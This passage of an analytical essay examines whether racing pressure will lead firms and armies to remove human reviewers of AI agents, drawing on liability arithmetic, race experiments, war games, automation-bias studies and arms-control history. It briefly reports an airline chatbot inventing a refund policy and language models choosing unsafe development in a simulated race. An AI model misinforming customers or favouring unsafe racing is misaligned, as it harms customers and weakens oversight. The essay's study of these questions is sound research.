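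Critics accept some of the argument about speed but deny that it proves much. *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics and says that their best arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction. He notes that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. That measure requires the systems to succeed only half the time, so the trend is compatible with Narayanan's finding about reliability. But Williams's objection also applies to human approvers. If unreliability is the only reason to keep the doctor, slow progress only delays the doctor's removal.

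### When the firm pays for its mistakes

Liability could restrain firms even when their systems work. Narayanan and Kapoor write that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by cutting back on safety because other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and that this competition ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is driverless cars, where they believe safety helped to cause success. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after running it with a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and in 2025 it was too early to say how much that would hurt the company. Their explanation is plausible, but four companies are a small sample. Even Waymo eventually removed the driver, so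 its caution affected how it deployed full autonomy but didn't stop it from doing so.

A firm that has to pay for the harm its agents cause may keep a human reviewer, because a review can cost less than the harm it prevents. In an invented example, a review costs $4 per decision, and dropping the reviewer adds one error in every 10,000 decisions. Each error does $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 per decision. A firm that pays for all of that harm would keep the reviewer, but one that pays for only a fifth of it, or $2, would not.

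Now suppose the agent improves, and the number of extra errors halves repeatedly:

| Extra errors without a reviewer | Expected harm per decision | Firm that pays all of it | Firm that pays a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10.00 | Keeps the reviewer | Drops the reviewer |
| 1 in 20,000 | $5.00 | Keeps the reviewer | Drops the reviewer |
| 1 in 40,000 | $2.50 | Drops the reviewer | Drops the reviewer |
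| 1 in 80,000 | $1.25 | Drops the reviewer | Drops the reviewer |

The firm that is liable for all the harm stops using human reviewers once the agent's error rate has halved twice, because it would then have to spend $160,000 on reviews to prevent one error that does $100,000 of harm. Liability makes a firm take the harm seriously, but it gives the firm no reason to keep a reviewer whose work costs more than the harm it prevents.

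Firms would keep human reviewers longer where errors do more harm. If each error did $10 million of harm, the firm that pays for all of it would drop its reviewer only after the rate of extra errors had halved eight times, to about one in 2.6 million. The firm that pays for a fifth of the harm would drop its reviewer after six halvings. Full liability should therefore keep people involved longest in the most dangerous fields, provided that someone can trace the harm and the firm can pay for it.

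Harm is easiest to trace when there is one victim and a clear record. In 2024, Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. But if a lending agent turns down slightly too many good applicants from one district, none of them can detect the pattern from their own rejection. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where market forces arguably did not restrain companies enough. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, while competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more.

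Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose the same $10 of expected harm per decision comes from an error that happens once in 10 million decisions and does $100 million of damage. A firm worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $2 per decision. It therefore drops the reviewer, who costs $4 per decision, even though it is legally liable for all of the damage.

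Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would charge the firm about $10 more per decision for working without a reviewer, so keeping the reviewer would be cheaper. But the insurer would need to know whether the reviewer reads the cases, and to estimate the likelihood of an accident that may never have happened before. If it can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it will charge them all the same premium, and a firm can still save $4 per decision by claiming reviews it doesn't do. Insurance also can't compensate for a disaster that ruins both the firm and the insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a sufficiently powerful company might "take down civilization with it" before it went out of business.

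### When the reviewer makes things worse

Once an agent outperforms people at a task, safety can become a reason to remove the people. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, but prescription renewals might be one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent working alone makes five harmful errors in 100,000 cases. A reviewer would catch two of them, but would also wrongly overrule the agent in three other cases and harm those patients. The total with the reviewer is six harmful errors, so dropping the reviewer saves money and prevents one harmful error. Patients can also be harmed if they run out of medicine while waiting for approval. A hospital that kept its reviewers in these conditions would make its patients less safe, and a lawyer might eventually argue that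 it was negligent.

It is hard to establish that an agent has reached this point. Researchers at Flinders University warn in ICT Health's *Medical AI races ahead of safety, experts warn* that strong results in controlled studies don't automatically carry over to hospitals. Average error rates can also mislead, because doctors make different mistakes, while a faulty update could make one agent repeat the same mistake in every clinic at once. That risk alone might justify keeping reviewers, although a monitor that checked a sample of cases and could halt the agent would probably be cheaper. The safest arrangement might then be to let the agent act without approval but watch it closely.

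### Rules that someone can change

A regulator that can revoke a licence has real power, as the Cruise case shows. Utah's medical licensing board had less, and failed to get the Doctronic trial suspended. Narayanan lists regulation among the barriers to useful AI. He thinks there are often good reasons for it but says it must change for adoption to go ahead, so even on his optimistic account, some of today's prohibitions are temporary.

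In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. He accepted that its effects on jobs had been slow but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (May 2026), replied that governments should instead strengthen society's defences through ordinary policy. But they admitted that the United States is not good at ordinary policy, and that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. This weakens their earlier hope that regulation would fill the gaps that markets leave. They also pointed out that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption that holds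 back hospitals and banks.

A law can also require a reviewer more easily than it can make the reviewer pay attention. In the example above, a careful review costs $4. A glance and a signature might cost 20 cents and prevent almost nothing. If courts accept the signature as proof of care, the firm gets legal protection for 20 cents, and the threat of lawsuits encourages nominal oversight. That threat gives firms a reason to review carefully only if courts or insurers ask how many errors the reviewers catch.

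### What commanders want

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because the capabilities are classified and the dynamics are different. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, have made a similar argument about armies. Commanders want weapons that do what they intend, and a weapon that may hit its own side has little value, however fast it is. An army also cannot use terms of service to limit its losses when it kills its own soldiers.

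This gives commanders a selfish reason to avoid friendly fire, but a much weaker one to protect civilians on the other side. Whether they hold back also depends on how dangerous it is to require human approval. Suppose an air-defence battery lets through ten of every hundred incoming missiles when an officer must approve each shot. When it fires by itself, it lets through only two, but it also shoots down one friendly aircraft a month. The commander will insist on approval in peacetime, when no missiles come, but may save lives by switching it off under heavy attack. Enemy jamming creates similar pressure, because a drone that needs permission to fire is useless when it can't contact its operator.

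Governments have a similar reason to be careful with civilian AI, because accidents caused by lax rules mostly hurt their own citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose local dangers led to a backlash in many countries. They concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

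### Where the two arguments disagree

In many situations, the incentive argument and the racing argument lead to the same prediction. On both arguments, firms will keep approvers while agents are too unreliable to be profitable alone, and drop them when outsiders bear most of the harm or when the agent does better without them. The predictions differ when approvers still prevent more harm than they cost, the firm would have to pay for that harm, and rivals gain by moving faster.

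The firm in the first example pays for all the harm its agent causes, so it spends $4 per decision on a reviewer who prevents $10 of harm. Suppose a rival drops its reviewers and answers customers in seconds, and the careful firm loses $7 of business per decision because it is slower. Review now costs the firm $11, more than the harm it prevents, so the firm drops it, though neither the agent nor the law has changed. The racing argument assumes that such losses are large, while the incentive argument assumes that they are small or that accidents will soon erase the rival's advantage.

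How soon a rival that skips reviews learns of its mistake depends on the kind of harm. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong, it pays for an extra $100,000 error about once a day and learns quickly. If the harm is instead one $100 million disaster in 10 million decisions, the rival can expect to operate for almost three years before the first one. By then it will have saved $40 million on reviews, and the careful firm may have dropped its own reviews or closed. Ordinary incentives should therefore work best against frequent, traceable errors, such as wrong prescriptions or bad loans. They are least likely to work where disasters are rare and huge, or where one side can win before the losses occur.

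## Experiments, crisis games and surveys

The racing and incentive arguments lead to different predictions about whether a careful firm will copy a careless rival that starts to win customers. Researchers can't test this on real companies, but they can put people in a small race and pay them according to the result.

### A race for a prize of £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a two-player game with participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had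 gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round, but they raised the winner's risk of a setback at the end, which would wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. Losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

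For players who make the same choice in every round, the researchers' formulas give these expected earnings in points:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| You play safe, your rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| You play unsafe, your rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, a player earns more by playing unsafely, whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt.

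Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured with a separate paid gamble, to influence how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves.

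The researchers added the 10% group, which played unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but hard to interpret, because they recruited this group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers choose what to test after seeing some of the results. A rival's unsafe move in one round predicted a player's own unsafe move in the next, with a coefficient of about 0.61, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.8. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose the unsafe one about 65% of the time after a rival's unsafe move. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own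 baseline, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is statistically significant only if the regression includes each player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

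A player may copy a rival for reasons other than fear, since copying is also a selfish player's best choice in the table at the two higher risk levels. Copying can also sustain caution, as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group developed the technology alone. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so participants never had to weigh a prize against harm to others.

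### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, while people averaged 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

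Such results are weak evidence of how people behave. A smaller model that the team tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When the team's prompt described a model's company executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one, unsafe moves rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured taste for risk made almost no difference. A researcher who used language models to simulate a company's board would therefore get results that depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

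The study's second look at the human data is more useful. The team, which includes Fernández Domingos and Han, re-ran their regression and got almost identical coefficients. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that new volunteers would behave the same way. The team also sorted all the players' moves into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. If companies differ as much as these volunteers did, the average company may matter less than the most reckless one, because a single firm that drops its safeguards can give the others a reason to follow.

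### Experts playing companies and states

People who work on AI have played out such races at greater length. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams of two or three act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. In it, a team takes up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version in which a score for "world chaos" represented the harm that AI products did to everyone.

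Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. In only a few games did players agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After such an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into verification.

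Teams playing companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves near the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had developed such AI, and those games often went better.

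In quite a few games, players representing American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policies, though some refused.

In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain these results. But the rules gave players reasons to race. Each team had its own victory conditions, and play ended around the time somebody deployed the most advanced AI, so a company that cut corners never had to face a lawsuit or win back customers later.

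The facilitators had even more influence over the results. The three who ran the games had helped design them, and also co-wrote the paper. They made AI progress faster in the games than they expected it to be in reality, and they designed the rules so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. The rules therefore partly produced their finding that governments react too slowly. They also relied heavily on memory, because they had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

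### Deference to machines and distrust of them

A firm or army that resists the pressure to race and keeps its human approvers may still get only nominal oversight. Approvers may accept a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion), and either mistake can kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

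Kahn and her co-authors compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. To make the groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

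On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Among trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

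Military training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. They were also better at the task. In practice, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Reported rates of algorithm aversion were almost the same for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), but these figures are hard to accept as a measure of distrust. The AI's advice was right in about half the trials, so the figures imply that both groups rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. This may be because the analysis, judging by its number of trials, appears to include cases where the respondent had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust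 from confidence in one's first answer.

Automation bias is probably stronger in real work than in this experiment. An AI that is wrong half the time gives people good reason to check it, whereas a useful agent would be right almost every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better agent may therefore leave its reviewer less able to catch its rare mistakes. The respondents also judged only ten aircraft each, too few to show what happens to a reviewer's attention after several hundred approvals.

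### What the public and the experts say

Public opinion could restrain governments even if their officers trusted the machines. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal tasks to lethal force with no human control. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

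Earlier polls also found opposition to fully autonomous weapons. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed them in 2018, and 73% in ten EU countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban in 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an advocacy group, commissioned both polls.

This opposition might weaken under threat. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports surveys of Americans in which average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03 in general and 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for national security. But the racing argument depends on support rising because a rival has deployed such weapons, and a question about national security can't show whether support rose for that reason or from a general sense of danger.

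In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, a further sign that fear may not produce restraint. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that some respondents regard dangerous AI as a strategic necessity. If they are right, warnings about military AI could increase demand for it. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who pay more attention to AI might see both more danger and more military value in it.

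Experts regard competition as one of the more serious risks from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, where participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which a race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. They rated the expected severity of this risk at 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest-rated risks.

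The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The estimate fell to about 7% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks from AI. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined "pragmatic" loosely, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

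The lower figure estimates what would happen if companies and governments made the effort, not how likely they are to make it. The experts named the pressure to race and the advantage of moving first among the causes of the worst risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and to the companies that develop general-purpose AI, which are also the ones under that pressure.

### From volunteers to boards

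Surveys record what people say, and a Delphi study records what experts expect. The two experiments observed behavior, though with little at stake. In both, people's attitudes did little to predict their behavior. Willingness to take risks in the paid gamble did not predict unsafe moves in the race, and general beliefs about AI did not predict whether people followed its wrong advice in the aircraft task. These results are also a reason for caution about executives' statements, including those by Hassabis and Amodei about a joint pause.

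Role-play is harder to classify, but players' choices are closer to an expert forecast than to corporate conduct. Someone who plays Alphabet and races to deploy is showing how they think Alphabet would behave, or how they think they can win the game. They may know far more about AI than a paid volunteer, but they are not spending Alphabet's money or risking its reputation.

Volunteers can stand in for a board in testing whether people tend to respond to a rival's last move, but they are a poor guide to how often a board would choose the unsafe option. The volunteers decided alone and anonymously, within two minutes, and saw their rival's move immediately. A board has lawyers, weeks to deliberate and shareholders who can remove it, but it may not learn for months that a competitor has stopped checking its agents' work. Larger stakes could make a board more or less cautious, since both an accident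 and a lost race would do it more harm.

Using students as subjects raises the same difficulty. West Point cadets will become officers, but at 22 they have not commanded a unit under fire, and cabinets consist of older people who answer to voters. Cadets and members of the public of similar age and education differed by a factor of two in how often they followed bad advice, which shows how risky it is to substitute one group for another. The cadets were also deciding whether to trust a machine's recommendation, whereas a defence minister must decide whether the machine needs anyone's approval at all.

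## Weapons that were restrained and weapons that spread

Governments have faced similar decisions about earlier weapons. They have agreed to give up poison gas, germ weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, and once agreed on rules for how submarines could attack merchant ships. Some of these agreements held through wars, while others collapsed soon after the fighting began.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared such cases to find out why some weapons were restrained and others spread. They count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do, and they attribute success to desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and threats to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the line between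 allowed and forbidden is clear, whether armies can obey the rule in practice, whether states can see one another's violations, and how many states must agree.

They consider military value the most important of these. A state that gives up a nearly useless weapon loses very little, so its decision is closer to non-adoption than to restraint.

| Weapon | Military value | Clarity of the line | Can others see cheating? | Who enforces the rule | Record in war |
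|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Very high | Clear for new nuclear states | Often, because production needs large plants | Inspectors, exporters, powerful allies | No use since 1945, but the owners keep them |
| Biological | Doubtful | Clear | Rarely | Almost nobody | No known large-scale use since 1945, despite a huge secret programme |
| Chemical | Moderate | Clear | Use is visible, stockpiles less so | Enemies who can retaliate, and inspectors since 1997 | Mostly held between powers that could retaliate |
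| Blinding lasers | Low | Clear but narrow | Partly | Almost nobody | No hard test so far |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Very high | Complicated | Yes | Enemies who can retaliate | Collapsed |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, higher for states that fear invasion | Clear | Usually, once someone lays them | Other members, through criticism | Five members left because of a war next door |

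### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Kennedy was warning about what could happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his figure and today's doesn't measure what diplomacy achieved. But *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and governments abandoned most of them.

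The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered these governments help with civilian nuclear power if they promised not to acquire the bomb and accepted inspections. The treaty did not constrain states that rejected these terms. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own, and in the 1970s the United States used its position as protector to press South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Export controls made nuclear technology harder to get. After India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate what they would sell.

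These controls relied on a physical bottleneck. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. Enriching it that far usually takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium, the other route, takes a reactor and a plant to process its fuel. Exporters can therefore withhold the material and equipment a weapons program needs, and inspectors can count them.

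Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed this, the international inspectorate gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports the same pattern across three types of nuclear agreement, with significant failures in early verification systems but no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each type. Violations that were never detected would not appear in this record.

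Of the states that have built their own nuclear weapons, only South Africa has dismantled them all. Scharre and Lamberth explain the contrast with chemical weapons by military value, arguing that nuclear weapons, though more horrible than gas, give their owners a decisive advantage. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that states can stop others from acquiring a weapon than that they will give up an advantage they already have.

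### Gas and germs

Gas was less decisive than the bomb but still useful in battle. Soldiers who fear a gas attack have to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Yet the main powers didn't use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War. Some did use it against people who couldn't retaliate. Germany murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale, and Japan used gas against Chinese troops.

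The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, and all the major powers kept stocks of gas. In 1940, British commanders planned to use mustard gas on their own beaches if Germany invaded. The protocol set a clear rule, but fear of retaliation probably did more to make armies obey it.

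Later violations fit this explanation. Iraq used gas in the 1980s against Iran, which had little ability to retaliate with gas, and then against its own Kurdish population. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned possession as well as use and provided for inspections. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over its declared stockpile for destruction, but its government later attacked its own people again, with sarin and chlorine. Inspectors couldn't make Syria declare everything it had, and chlorine has too many civilian uses to confiscate.

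The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because its planners doubted that germs would be very useful in battle. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian work. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow didn't acknowledge the programme until 1992.

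A clear line and a strong taboo were therefore not enough to stop a government that could hide what it was doing. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly show that it had stopped, so even honest restraint did little to reassure the Soviet Union. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same problem of hidden progress, because they can't respond to a slowdown they can't see.

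### Submarines

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, which Germany also accepted, set conditions for attacks on merchant ships. Unless a ship refused to stop or resisted a search, a submarine had to bring the ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Lifeboats didn't count as safety on the open sea, and a submarine had no room for survivors. To obey, it had to give up its main protection, concealment, and wait on the surface beside a ship that might be armed or might radio for help.

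Germany gradually loosened its restrictions in the first months of the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Both governments had accepted the rule in peacetime, when they gave up nothing by obeying it.

Scharre and Lamberth argue from this case and the failed limits on bombing cities that complete bans tend to last, while rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others break down in war. They suggest that a total ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked better. That seems doubtful, because Britain proposed abolishing submarines between the wars, and France, among others, refused to give up a cheap weapon against stronger navies. States agree to complete bans mostly on weapons they can spare, and this, rather than their completeness, may be why those bans last longer.

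### Blinding lasers

By early 1995, manufacturers were advertising lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. That October, states adopted a protocol banning weapons designed to do this, before any army had used them widely. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 parties to the protocol as of July 2024.

The ban is narrow. It allows lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and "dazzlers" that blind people only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think it succeeded partly because armies could get much the same battlefield effect less cruelly. They also approve of the ban's focus on what a weapon is meant to do rather than on its technical details, which change faster than treaties.

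The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for acting before a weapon spreads, and the Pentagon cancelled a research programme shortly before it was agreed. But governments gave up little by accepting the ban. None has since fought a war in which blinding lasers seemed likely to decide the outcome, so nobody knows whether the ban would hold in one.

### Mines and the war in Ukraine

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines, after talks that required every state's agreement had produced only modest limits. Members may not use, make, store or transfer the mines, and must destroy their stockpiles within four years. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

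After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. Lebanon has joined in the meantime, and the treaty had 162 members in November, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which also describes new use of mines by both Russia and Ukraine.

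The Mine Ban Treaty still restrains most of its members, but most of them don't expect an invasion. The five that left concluded that mines would help to stop a Russian attack, and they couldn't expect Russia to refrain from using mines just because they did. The other members had little power to stop them from leaving. At a meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret", according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

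The United States limited its use of mines without joining the treaty. Abramson notes that for decades it produced no new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Over the same period it transferred them only to Ukraine, in 2024. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo that lifted the geographic limits on their use and let commanders decide when to lay mines that deactivate themselves. Because the restraint was unilateral, one official could end it without consulting other countries.

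Leaving the treaty was slower. A member has to give six months' notice and can't complete its withdrawal while it is at war. A state that has scrapped its mines also has to buy or make new ones, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to start production. These delays give neighbours time to notice and keep a government from legally abandoning the rule mid-battle. Ukraine tried to do so anyway, which shows that the legal obstacle counts for little when a country is fighting for its survival.

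### How well the explanations hold up

The mine withdrawals are a useful test of Scharre and Lamberth's account because they happened after it was published in 2022. The account listed the mine ban among the complete bans that had largely succeeded because they were clear. The ban is just as clear now, but states left anyway. The withdrawals fit better with two of the account's other claims, that a weapon's perceived value can change over time and that fear of an enemy's response, more than law, restrains states during a war. Russia had never accepted the ban and was already using mines, so its neighbours could leave without fear of ending any Russian restraint.

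An account with this many factors can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because a failed ban can always be put down to either the weapon's usefulness or a missing condition of feasibility. The account is more useful as a list of things to check in advance. Low military value is the most reliable item on the list, but even that is partly a matter of opinion, and rivals may disagree about it. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons that the United States thought it could do without.

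The longest restraint that Scharre and Lamberth describe was Japan's on firearms, which did not depend on an agreement between rivals. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the 1500s. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of Japan in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city and ordered almost no guns from them, and the country largely did without firearms for 250 years. A government with no serious competitor could give up an effective weapon with little risk, as the racing models would predict.

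Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, gives more weight to ideas and the people who spread them. From the history of nuclear weapons he draws three lessons:

- Norms that governments build into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon.
- Organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion.
- Complex military systems remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from the way their parts interact and which careful operators can't rule out.

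Norms seem to have influenced even states that no treaty bound, such as the United States in its use of mines. They failed to stop the Soviet biological programme, which was secret, and they also failed near Russia's border, where the threat was greatest. Experts helped bring about the laser ban, for which the International Committee of the Red Cross gathered evidence and held specialist meetings. But the Soviet programme also depended on a large community of experts, who kept it secret for years. Scientists' knowledge supports restraint only if they want restraint and are free to speak.

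Maas concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate for many military uses of AI, because a person in the loop may not understand the system well enough to prevent a failure. If so, states could agree to require human approval, obey the agreement, and still face much of the danger of accidents.

Inspection is another disputed explanation. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% provided no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse when trust fades.

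Their figures measure how common oversight is, not whether it makes agreements last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and included inspections, expired in February 2026 without a successor, while the laser ban has no inspections and still stands. But this comparison is biased against inspections, because states demand them mainly for weapons they badly want to keep. Scharre and Lamberth argue more convincingly that states need some way of seeing what others do, and that satellites or ordinary observation can be enough if the weapon is hard to hide.

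### What autonomous software has in common with these weapons

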